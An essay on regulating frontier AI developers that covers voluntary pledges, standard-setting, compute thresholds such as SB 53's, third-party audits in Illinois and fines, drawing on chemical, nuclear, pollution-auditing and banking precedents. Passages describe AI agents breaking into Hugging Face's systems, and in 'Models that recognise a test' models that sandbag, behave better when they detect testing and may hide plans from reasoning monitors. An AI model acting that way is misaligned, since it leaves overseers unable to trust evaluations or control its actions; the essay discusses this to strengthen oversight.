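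Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger studied a longer period, up to 2001. They estimated in one 2013 paper that the programme raised members' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants, and found in another that it reduced accidents by about two-thirds. This is probably because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and makes the news, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on the neighbours. If AI developers behave similarly, they will be more likely to keep promises that protect their own products and reputations than promises that mainly protect outsiders.

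Companies are more likely to keep their pledges when regulators monitor them, according to Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010). They studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had joined a federal programme that reduced penalties for companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations. Plants were more likely to follow through on their pledges if regulators closely monitored both them and their competitors, and less likely if they had a poor compliance record.

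Short and Toffel also found that plants followed through more when they had joined without an explicit threat of sanctions. Inspections seem to have made willing companies more reliable, whereas companies that joined under pressure often did little more than sign. This suggests that AI companies may not keep pledges they make to head off regulation.

### How nuclear operators policed each other

American nuclear operators built a stronger system after the Three Mile Island accident by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. Every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because the operators believed that one more serious accident anywhere could put them all out of business.

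The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams of inspectors, including engineers from other companies, into each plant. It grades the plants and reveals the grades to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, which embarrasses badly run companies. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance premiums. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. INPO isn't solely responsible for the drop, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules over the same period.

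The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO depended on the commission. INPO had criticised the plant for years, with little effect. In 1987 the commission shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board to change the management, and top executives left the following year.

The chemical and nuclear programmes both had written standards, broad membership and a recent disaster to motivate members. The nuclear programme also had inspectors who went inside the plants, and a public regulator that could close a plant if its owner ignored them. Publicity mattered less, since INPO kept its plant grades secret. An AI developer might similarly be more candid with expert inspectors than in a public report, as long as somebody could act on what the inspectors found.

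Frontier developers would find it harder to copy INPO than this comparison suggests. Most nuclear companies in the 1980s were regional monopolies, so they could share their mistakes without losing customers to each other. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. They have agreed under the White House accord to hire outside auditors, but the accord gives no public body the power to stop a developer that ignores its auditor's findings.

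## Who can write standards that stay current

The outside auditors that developers have agreed to hire need a standard to check against. Some argue that only developers can write it, because they have full access to the models and employ most of the experts. Critics reply that developers shouldn't decide how strict their own standards are.

A standard has to settle both how to measure a danger and how much of it to accept, and in practice these decisions are hard to separate. Both sides have a point, because developers know the most about measurement but have no special right to decide how much risk other people should bear.

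### From a threshold to a safeguard

Suppose the developer in the recurring example wants to turn its worry about cyberattacks into a rule its staff can apply. It begins by describing the ability that would be too dangerous. OpenAI's Critical level, for instance, covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI gives no number for "many", so someone must judge what counts as many before testing begins.

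The developer then needs a test, such as a cyber range, a simulated network that the model tries to break into. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a range with 32 steps. According to pointestimate's *How good is Mythos?*, it was the first model to complete every step, which it did in at least one of ten attempts.

Testers can count the steps a model completes, but somebody still has to judge whether one success in ten is enough to cross the threshold, given that a real attacker can keep trying. Anthropic says these ranges contain common weaknesses such as outdated software, so success on one may not mean that a model could break into a well-run bank. The score also depends on which tools the testers give the model and how hard they try to draw out its abilities. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) called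 this kind of testing "more art than science".

Other tests measure how much a model helps people. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which leading developers share safety methods, describes one for biological weapons. Novices attempt a simulation of the key steps with and without a model, and the testers compare their success rates. If 4 of 40 novices in a hypothetical hacking test broke in unaided and 12 of 40 did so with the model's help, the success rate would rise from 10% to 30%. The test would not show whether that rise is large enough to require a safeguard.

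The last step is to decide when the safeguard is good enough. Suppose testers send 10,000 harmful requests and the filters stop 99% of them. The 100 that get through might do no harm, or one might produce a working attack on hospital software. To call 99% adequate, someone has to guess how many attackers will try and what they will do with the answers, then decide how much harm is worth accepting for the model's benefits.

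Even people who agree with a company's decision may distrust the process behind it. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi thought Anthropic was right to release that model under its third level of safeguards, but that the company's process was breaking down and was not on track to give reliable answers for a later model.

Outsiders can do some of this work. A government institute ran the test that Mythos passed, and METR proposed safety frameworks before any company had published one. Outsiders still need developers to give them access and explain how the models work. It would be sensible for developers to help design the tests and for someone else to set the pass mark.

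### Four routes to a common standard

| Route | Who writes it | Speed | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks, with methods shared through the Frontier Model Forum | Developers | A company can change its framework in a day | None for the Forum's guidance; California can punish a company for breaking its own framework |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent experts, after comments from nearly 1,000 participants | About nine months | Voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act |
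| European standards bodies | Committees of experts, many of them from companies | Years | Companies that follow an officially recognised standard are presumed to comply with the law |
| CAISI guidance | US government staff, after public comment | Months or years | None, unless a law or contract refers to it |

The company route is the fastest, and its results can gain legal force indirectly. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. California could therefore come to expect companies to address a method that the Forum's members agree on. Google suggests that its proposed private regulator could also base rules on the Forum's guidelines. If the members agreed on a weak method, SB 53 and the proposed regulator would both spread it.

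Europe's Code of Practice is the best evidence that people outside the companies can write a usable text fairly quickly. Drafting began in September 2024, and the independent experts published three drafts before the final version. Developers commented on the drafts and attended workshops held for them, but did not control the text. The Code was due in May 2025 and appeared in July, about three weeks before the duties it explains took effect. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. However, the experts left each company to propose its own level of acceptable risk, which is the hardest part of the standard to write.

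The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have been much slower. In 2023 the Commission asked them for standards on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that selects job applicants. The bodies missed the April 2025 deadline, and that November the Commission proposed postponing the legal duties themselves, partly because the standards were not ready. These standards do not cover frontier models as such, but the delay suggests that if frontier rules had to wait for a consensus among dozens of national delegations, several generations of models could be released first.

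CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in 2023. Under its previous name, the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI released draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models in July 2024 and a second draft in January 2025. Unlike the other standard-setters, it has agreements to evaluate developers' models before release, which according to CSIS cover Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. CAISI can compare models from rival companies, which no single developer can do, so it is probably the best-placed American body to write common tests.

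### How a computing-power threshold ages

Legislators also have to decide which models a standard applies to. Many base this on the computing power used for training, because a company can estimate it before training starts. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a figure inspired by President Biden's 2023 executive order. No model had reached that figure at the time of the order.

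Three years later, many leading models still fall below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer operations than that.

The way the law counts operations does not solve the problem. The California Legislature included the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification in its count. A developer that spent 7 × 10²⁵ operations on the original run and 4 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning would reach 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the law would cover its model. But Anthropic's figures already include the later stages, according to the LessWrong forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

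The statute also doesn't mention the computing power used to generate training data, or to train a larger model whose answers are used to train a smaller one. A small model might acquire much of a large model's ability this way and stay under the limit. The European Commission's guidelines do count the computing power used to generate synthetic training data.

Anthropic has not said which models are below the threshold. A commenter on the LessWrong post guesses that they include Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8, while Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 are above it. If so, SB 53 did not require Anthropic to publish a transparency report for Opus 4.6. The company published a detailed system card anyway, but another developer might not.

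SB 53's whistleblower rules also cover smaller models. Once a company has trained one model above the threshold, the rules protect its safety staff who report catastrophic risks from any of its general-purpose models.

The threshold becomes outdated because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. Suppose that training becomes three times as efficient every year. If today's best model takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, the same model would take 10²⁶ next year and about 3.3 × 10²⁵ the year after, which is a third of the computing power that would bring it under the law.

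Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese report on a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. The proposal is more credible because McCandlish expects it to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, since he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. At the rate in the example, though, the lower figure would keep the threshold current for only about two more years.

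McCandlish also says that reliance on the 10²⁶ figure left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules. According to Pho, state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called the law's failure to cover the break-in a mistake. Even with a lower threshold, SB 53's definition of a reportable incident would probably have excluded it.

Other triggers would catch some of the models that escape. The table takes a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

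| Trigger | Would it catch the model? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁶ operations (California) | No | Goes out of date as training becomes more efficient |
| More than 10²⁵ operations (the EU, and Anthropic's proposal) | Yes | Goes out of date too, but later |
| Annual revenue above $500 million | Not in California, where it applies only to companies that also meet the computing test; yes, if it stood alone and the developer was large | Misses small companies |
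| Dangerous abilities (Senator Warner's July bill, and Google's proposal) | Yes | Nobody knows whether the law applies until someone has tested the model |
| Designation by officials (the EU) | Yes | Officials have to notice the model first |

Google calls the 10²⁶ figure a placeholder and wants NIST or the new private regulator to replace it promptly with a test of a model's abilities. Bommasani and colleagues had advised California in 2025 to provide ways to replace a measure as well as update its value. SB 53 only partly does so. The state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but they take effect only if the legislature passes them.

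The law directs the department to prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Computing power meets the first two criteria well but is hard for outsiders to verify, since developers usually keep their figures secret and outsiders had overestimated Anthropic's.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers limit themselves partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more computing power. But it doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as writing code, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in their ability to hack.

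The best solution is probably to combine triggers. A low computing threshold could determine which models a developer has to test, and the test results could determine which ones need strong safeguards. Officials would still need the power to designate dangerous models that used very little computing power.

### From principles to rules

Schuett and colleagues suggest a way to regulate before measurement is reliable. They would start with broad principles, such as a duty to keep risks at an acceptable level, and replace them with specific rules as knowledge grows. A rule might require an exact procedure for testing a model's hacking ability. Specific rules are easier to enforce, but companies can exploit their wording. Volkswagen, for example, designed diesel cars to pass emissions tests while polluting far more on the road.

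How specific a requirement should be depends on how well people understand the risk and whether they know what would reduce it. Who should write it depends on who has the expertise, who can update it quickly, and whose interests match the public's. Schuett and colleagues applied these tests in 2024 and concluded that nobody outside the companies was ready to set detailed capability thresholds. They thought lawmakers could already specify what information developers must report. A standards body could set a goal for filters and other protections against misuse, such as how well a model must resist attempts to trick it, and let the developer choose the method.

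The proposal depends on close supervision by regulators, who would need access to information, the power to correct bad practices and enough expertise to tell good safety plans from poor ones. Officials might even work permanently in the developers' offices. California has adopted the proposal's flexibility without most of the supervision, and without the principle that risks must be acceptable.

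The approach also assumes that regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. This is plausible when a company's plan has obvious gaps. It is less convincing for the filters that stop 99% of harmful requests, because an official who cannot say what percentage is adequate will also struggle to assess the company's argument that 99% is. Another assumption is that frontier developers are rich enough to cope with vague rules. Google is, but a lower computing threshold might bring in companies that are not.

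American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, from specific rules towards principles. The shift began in the 1990s, after regulators found that the rules were burdensome and had not prevented the Three Mile Island accident. Schuett and colleagues point out that nuclear regulators at first knew more than the industry, because the military had developed the technology. The case still shows that even experts can get detailed rules wrong.

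### When a standard is ready to become law

Lawmakers may act too late if they wait for better standards, but setting standards now may make bad ones permanent. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) calls this an "evidence dilemma" and presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules. The law can gather evidence only about the models it covers, which makes it more urgent to update the threshold for coverage.

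Five kinds of evidence would show that a test and its pass mark were ready to go into law:

- Separate teams test the same model and get similar results.
- The results predict what happens outside the laboratory, so that models with higher scores on cyber ranges also break into more real systems.
- The required safeguard works on several generations of models.
- Applied to past models, the rule would have caught the dangerous ones and few others. The 10²⁶ threshold fails this check if McCandlish is right about the Hugging Face incident.
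- The test stays useful for longer than officials need to revise it. Once models routinely complete every step of a cyber range, the range can no longer show which of them is the more dangerous.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the abilities that could speed up AI research are also getting harder to measure. A fixed legal limit on those abilities would therefore be premature.

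Other requirements don't depend on new ways of measuring risk. After the Hugging Face breach, it is clear that a developer should isolate a hacking test from the internet and stop it when an alarm goes off. Legislators could make these precautions compulsory immediately. They could express the pass mark for filters as a principle for now, set a fixed date to review it, and have someone other than the developers decide whether a number can replace it.

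## Whether outsiders can check what happens inside a lab

A pass mark for a model's filters does little good if nobody outside the company can check whether the model met it. An outside monitor, such as an auditor, an insurer or a government agency, would want to know which models a developer is training, how dangerous they are, whether the safeguards work, how staff use unreleased models, and what has gone wrong. No single source covers all of this.

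| What the monitor needs to know | Where to find it | What that can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Which models the company is training | Records of computing power, visits to data centres | Training on computers the company has not disclosed |
| How dangerous a model is | The company's test results, the monitor's own tests | Abilities that only more skilful testing would bring out |
| Whether the safeguards work | Access to the model with its filters on and off | Changes the company makes after the test |
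| How staff use unreleased models | Interviews, usage logs, on-site inspection | Teams that the monitor did not visit |
| What has gone wrong | Incident reports, whistleblowers, victims | Incidents that nobody noticed or dared to report |

Company documents help with every row, but they mostly show what the company intended. A company may state in its framework that a committee reviews every release, but outsiders need interviews or meeting records to find out whether the committee had an hour or a week for each review.

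The evidence about the Hugging Face breach was scattered among OpenAI's employees, its monitoring tool and the victim's servers. OpenAI's published documents did not reveal the problem.

### From sending questions to seeing inside the model

An auditor with "black-box" access can send requests to a model and read the answers, but cannot see how the model produces them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this as the minimum for an informative audit, because it gives the auditor evidence about the actual system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that a serious audit needs more. With "white-box" access, which includes the model's weights, an auditor can search for failures more efficiently, study how the model reaches an answer, and retrain it slightly to bring out hidden abilities.

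At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary customer, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Companies usually set the terms in confidential contracts and often updated their models without letting evaluators test them again. The paper proposes four levels of assurance to show how far an audit can be trusted.

| Level | Length | Access | What the auditor could conclude | What could stay hidden |
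|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on and off; some documents and key staff | Standard tests found no sign of a particular danger | Abilities that need more skilful testing; gaps between documents and practice |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals; samples of logs; release decisions; staff in several departments | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release rules in the cases examined | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs |
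| 3. High | Several years | Full access to models, training data, computing records and relevant messages | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring system |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records from the hardware; unannounced inspections by several teams | The company's claims hold even if it is trying hard to cheat | Very little |

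For the developer whose filters against cyberattacks need six more weeks, level 1 would be enough to show that the filters are weak, because the auditor could send a few thousand harmful requests and count how many get through. The auditor would probably need level 2 to discover that the engineers had asked for more time, or that managers had run a test five times and reported the best result. The auditor would need level 3 to be fairly sure that the company was not also training a stronger model it had never mentioned.

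Many of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and would benefit from more auditing, but they are frank about what the cheaper audits miss. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits. They recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the leading ones. In January 2026 they thought level 2 could be ready by the middle of that year, and levels 3 and 4 possibly during 2027 if serious investment began soon.

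Audits also go out of date, sometimes within days, because companies keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues therefore want findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption behind them no longer holds.

### What Illinois will require

Illinois will be the first American state to require outside audits, starting in January 2028. Under the state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to check whether it has followed its safety framework and met related duties. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the results.

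The act gives auditors fairly broad access to documents. The company must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, although it may insist on supervised reading and forbid notes. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail and explain any material deviation from the rules. Because those rules ban misleading statements about catastrophic risk, a thorough auditor should ask whether the company's published test results are true.

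The act is weaker on access to models and staff. It does not expressly entitle the auditor to test a model or interview staff, so a developer could argue that documents are enough. An audit of documents alone would not reach even level 1. The audit also does not have to cover the duty to report incidents, which is in a separate section of the act. The state receives a redacted copy of the audit report, so officials may never read the most important passages.

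It is also unclear who will do the audits. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers*, point out that the act creates no licence, registry or disciplinary board for auditors. Accounting firms know how to check compliance but have little expertise in frontier models. Specialist evaluation labs have that expertise, but many have research relationships with the developers. The Malackowskis co-founded an AI assurance company and so have a commercial interest in the new profession, but the law firm Latham & Watkins also expects few qualified auditors at first.

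NetChoice, an industry group, objected that developers and auditors could not feasibly comply with the bill by 2028. Technology lobbyists now plan to seek changes before the law takes effect (Miller, 2026, *Illinois AI oversight law enacted, but questions loom over implementation*). The shortage of auditors might justify starting with narrower audits, but it is a poor reason to drop the audit requirement, since few firms will train auditors until developers have to hire them.

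Other governments have been more hesitant. California's legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it, according to CSIS. Europe's Code of Practice requires outside evaluation, but developers can skip it if their model is similar to one already considered safe or if they cannot find suitable experts. The second exception could apply often while experts are scarce.

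The White House accord, under which six companies are due to hire auditors by 31 December, leaves even more to the developers. Desai (2026), chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its safeguards, or agree a scope so narrow that it excludes the main risks. Schellman sells AI assurance and would probably gain business from stricter qualifications, but the criticism seems right because companies can meet the December deadline by hiring almost anybody.

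### When factories chose their own auditors

The best evidence on whether it matters who picks and pays the auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, many heavily polluting factories there have had to hire private auditors, who measure emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. Some of the safeguards were stricter than those in Illinois. Auditors needed a certificate from the regulator, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose the certificate for filing a false report.

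Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their two-year experiment covered 473 factories, about half of which kept the old arrangement. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of the measurements.
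- They had independent engineers repeat a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers'.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit, and suspiciously many readings fell just below it. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

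The changes reduced false reports of compliance by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the old incentives caused more of the false reporting than individual dishonesty did. The factories' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings normally vary), with the biggest reductions at the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties.

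The experiment cannot show which change mattered most. Duflo and colleagues think the changes reinforced each other. Repeating the readings would have done little, for example, if factories could still have chosen the most lenient auditor.

### How far the result applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold in other industries, and AI differs from pollution in important ways. A second engineer can measure emissions from the same chimney, and a second team can rerun a hacking test on the same version of a model, but two honest experts may disagree about whether a company's safety case is convincing.

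Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. With only three or four qualified AI auditors, random assignment would not change much by itself. Each auditor might also get most of its income from one or two developers, and Brundage and colleagues blame this kind of dependence for accounting failures such as Enron and Wirecard.

This makes it more important to change who pays the auditors. Illinois forbids developers to pay for a favourable result, but a developer can still hire a more lenient auditor the following year. Levi and colleagues explain that the act already lets the state's emergency management agency charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of administering the law. Legislators could extend that fee to cover the audits and let the agency assign the auditors. CAISI or another laboratory could then repeat a random fifth of the tests. Brundage and colleagues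 would require independent payment only from level 3 upwards, but the Gujarat experiment is a good argument for starting earlier.

### When banks measured their own risks

Even an honest auditor will often start from the developer's own measurements. Experience in banking suggests that such measurements can become less reliable when a costly rule depends on them.

Rules that Germany introduced in 2007 let large banks use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. A lower estimate meant the bank needed less capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Supervisors had to approve the models, but many banks had more than 100 of them, with thousands of parameters.

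The supervisors approved the models gradually, so two banks could lend to the same firm in the same year while only one bank's estimate of default risk affected how much capital it needed. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares these estimates and finds that they were 22–29% lower where they affected capital. If the rules had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

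The banks also charged higher interest on the loans covered by the new rules, which suggests they knew the true risk. The understatement was worst at banks that were short of capital. But estimates for existing borrowers did not suddenly fall when the rules began to apply to them, so staff were probably not just rewriting old numbers. Behn and colleagues think the rules changed the banks' incentives, which made the models less accurate.

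A safety framework creates a similar temptation, because a model that crosses a threshold in the developer's own tests needs expensive safeguards. Testers can keep the model below the threshold without falsifying a score, by giving it fewer tools or by stopping after two days when they would have found more in a week.

The understatement could also last longer in AI. Researchers could compare the banks' estimates with thousands of real defaults, but there is no similar record of catastrophes for checking estimates of catastrophic risk. An auditor could instead look for figures that the developer produces for another purpose, the equivalent of the banks' interest rates. For example, the auditor should ask for an explanation if a company tells customers that its model finds software flaws as well as an expert does, but tells officials that the model is far below the hacking threshold.

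### What incident reports and employees can add

An auditor samples a company's work and may miss the one test that went wrong. Incident reports can reveal what an auditor misses, but only if the developer notices the incident and the law covers it. In Illinois, the 72-hour reporting deadline starts when the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. OpenAI says it learned from Hugging Face about the break-in by its own models. Even after OpenAI learned of it, Illinois would probably not have required a report, because its definition of an incident is about as narrow as California's.

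Europe's definition of a reportable incident is wider. Its Code of Practice gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, according to CSIS. Illinois will also take reports from the public, so a victim could alert the state directly, but officials are required to review only the reports that developers send.

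Employees can report dangers before anyone is hurt. Like California, Illinois protects only employees whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who discovers a dangerous shortcut may therefore have no protection under the Illinois act. California's vetoed SB 1047 would also have covered some contractors.

Large developers in Illinois must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates on the company's investigation to the person who made the report. This would help where managers do not know about a problem, but it would have helped less at OpenAI, where executives had reportedly already heard the warnings. An employee can also be wrong or know only some of the facts, so a report is most useful when an outside auditor or official has the authority to follow it up. At level 4, Brundage and colleagues would reward whistleblowers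 who revealed hidden computing power.

### Models that recognise a test

Gujarat's factories knew when the auditors were coming and could run their pollution controls just for the visit. An AI model may also behave differently during a test, even if no one at the company arranges it. When the situation looks like a test, the model may follow its rules more closely, or it may perform below its real ability (which researchers call "sandbagging").

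In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates models, reported that they had trained models to stop secretly breaking rules. The models broke rules secretly much less often in later tests, but they also remarked more often in their written reasoning that they were probably being tested. Further experiments suggested that recognising the test accounted for part of the improvement. Today's models are more capable and are probably at least as good at recognising a test.

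A clean result at level 1 is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at level 2 to investigate sandbagging using the model's internals. Auditors could also study records of ordinary use, where the model's inputs contain fewer signs of testing, but the company would have to protect its customers' privacy.

A model's written reasoning is one of the most useful things an auditor can read, because it sometimes reveals a plan to break a rule before the model acts. In July 2025, researchers from several leading developers and institutes warned that newer models might become harder to monitor this way. If a company penalises a model for writing down bad plans, the model may learn to carry them out without writing them down. Future models might also do more of their reasoning in a form that people cannot read.

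An auditor who finds nothing suspicious in a model's reasoning still needs to know how the company trained the model, which querying it cannot reliably reveal. Illinois could require developers to tell their auditors whether they had rewarded or penalised the content of a model's reasoning. This would cost companies very little and would not expose the model's weights.

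## Whether penalties would change a developer's decisions

An auditor who finds that a developer broke its safety framework can report the breach but cannot punish it. If the executives expect to gain more from breaking the framework than they would lose from the punishment, they may break it anyway.

### What a fine has to outweigh

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard reasoning in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it exceeds the gain from the breach.

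Take the developer whose filters against cyberattacks need six more weeks. Suppose that releasing the model now would bring in an extra $200 million in profit and that the executives see a 30% chance of a fine (both figures are invented). The fine would have to exceed $200 million ÷ 0.3, or about $667 million, to make them wait.

The 30% might combine a 75% chance that anyone notices the breach, an 80% chance that officials then bring a case, and a 50% chance that they win it (0.75 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.3). Perfect auditing would raise only the first figure, to 100%. The overall chance would then rise to 40%, and a fine of just over $500 million would be enough to deter the breach.

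A developer can gain a lot by skipping safeguards. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said stricter security for training and testing its models had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

The table shows the maximum fines in the example under three laws and one vetoed bill. They are calculated for a first violation by a developer that has $30 billion in annual turnover and spent $1 billion on computing power to train the model.

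| Law | Maximum fine | Maximum in the example | Expected cost at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | $300,000 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million | $300,000 |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | 10% of the cost of computing power for a first violation, 30% for later ones | $100 million | $30 million |
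| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $900 million | $270 million |

Only the European fine would cost the developer more than the $200 million it stands to gain. California's fine would be too small even if the developer were certain to pay it. An earlier version of SB 53 had a maximum fine of $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis, but that is only a twentieth of the gain. SB 1047 was much harsher, but its fine would not have deterred this developer either, based on the figures in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

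The European fine would only narrowly deter the executives from releasing the model. The $900 million is a maximum, and if they expected to pay half of it, the expected cost would fall to $135 million and they would release the model. They would also release it if they thought the chance of the full fine was below about 22%. They could also launch early in the United States and wait six weeks before selling the model in Europe.

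A fine based on turnover is also a weaker deterrent for small companies. A start-up with $1 billion in turnover could be fined at most $30 million, however dangerous its model was. It might gain less than Google from an early launch, but a start-up that needs customers to survive may be the most tempted to launch early.

Executives do not consider only expected costs. Many would refuse to break the law however profitable it was. Others may care less about a fine than its expected cost implies, because shareholders pay it while the executives collect the bonus for a successful launch.

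### How to count violations

A small fine can become a large one if a court finds many violations. Under SB 53's penalty clause, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026), the amount depends on the violation's severity. But the clause does not specify whether selling a model with unfinished filters for six weeks counts as one violation or as 42, one for each day.

Counting each day separately would raise the maximum to $42 million. The state would need about 667 violations to reach the fine in the example, which is hard to imagine from a single release.

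California's older consumer protection law sets a much lower fine per violation but may allow the state to count many more violations. In its November lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If each of the roughly 80 times OpenAI lost control of its agents were a violation, the defendants would together owe only about $400,000. If each of the roughly 700 agents in the attack counted as a violation, they would owe about $3.5 million.

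The total could be far larger if the court counted misleading messages to the public. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the fine at $1,250 per violation but found more than 240,000 violations, including individual brochures and sales conversations. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public too, and says the company disclosed only 27 of the roughly 80 incidents. The state would still have to prove that particular statements were misleading and show how many people they were likely to reach.

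The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations. That alone would not deter the developer in the example. A 30% chance of losing the $200 million has an expected cost of $60 million, so the developer would still be $140 million ahead on average. Taking away the profit deters only if the developer is certain to lose it or has to pay something more.

### What reputation adds

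Damage to a company's reputation may cost more than the fine. John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo studied British financial firms in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017). When regulators announced a penalty, the firm's market value fell on average by nearly nine times the penalty, on top of the penalty itself.

Applying that multiple to SB 53 would give only about $9 million, but investors react to what a company did, not just to the size of its fine. A fall of less than 0.07% in the value of a $1 trillion developer would be a loss of $667 million. The prospect of losing even a few large customers if it were found to have lied about its safeguards could also deter a developer that the fine could not.

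However, Armour and colleagues found these reputational losses only when a firm had wronged its customers or investors, not outsiders. Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found a similar result for American polluters in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005). The companies' market value fell by about as much as they had to pay in fines and other legal costs, so there was little sign of a separate loss of reputation.

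A model with weak filters would also mostly harm people who aren't the developer's customers, so concern for reputation seems likely to deter developers from lying to customers more than from putting everyone else at risk.

### The first complaint under SB 53

In February 2026, about six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first public accusation that a developer had broken the law. It accused OpenAI of breaching its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI disputed the accusation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

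GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI classed as High risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for such a model, for example to stop it from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before releasing the model.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report published with the model, the company said it needed the extra safeguards only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy, but the company also said it had no definitive way to measure it and was relying on substitute tests.

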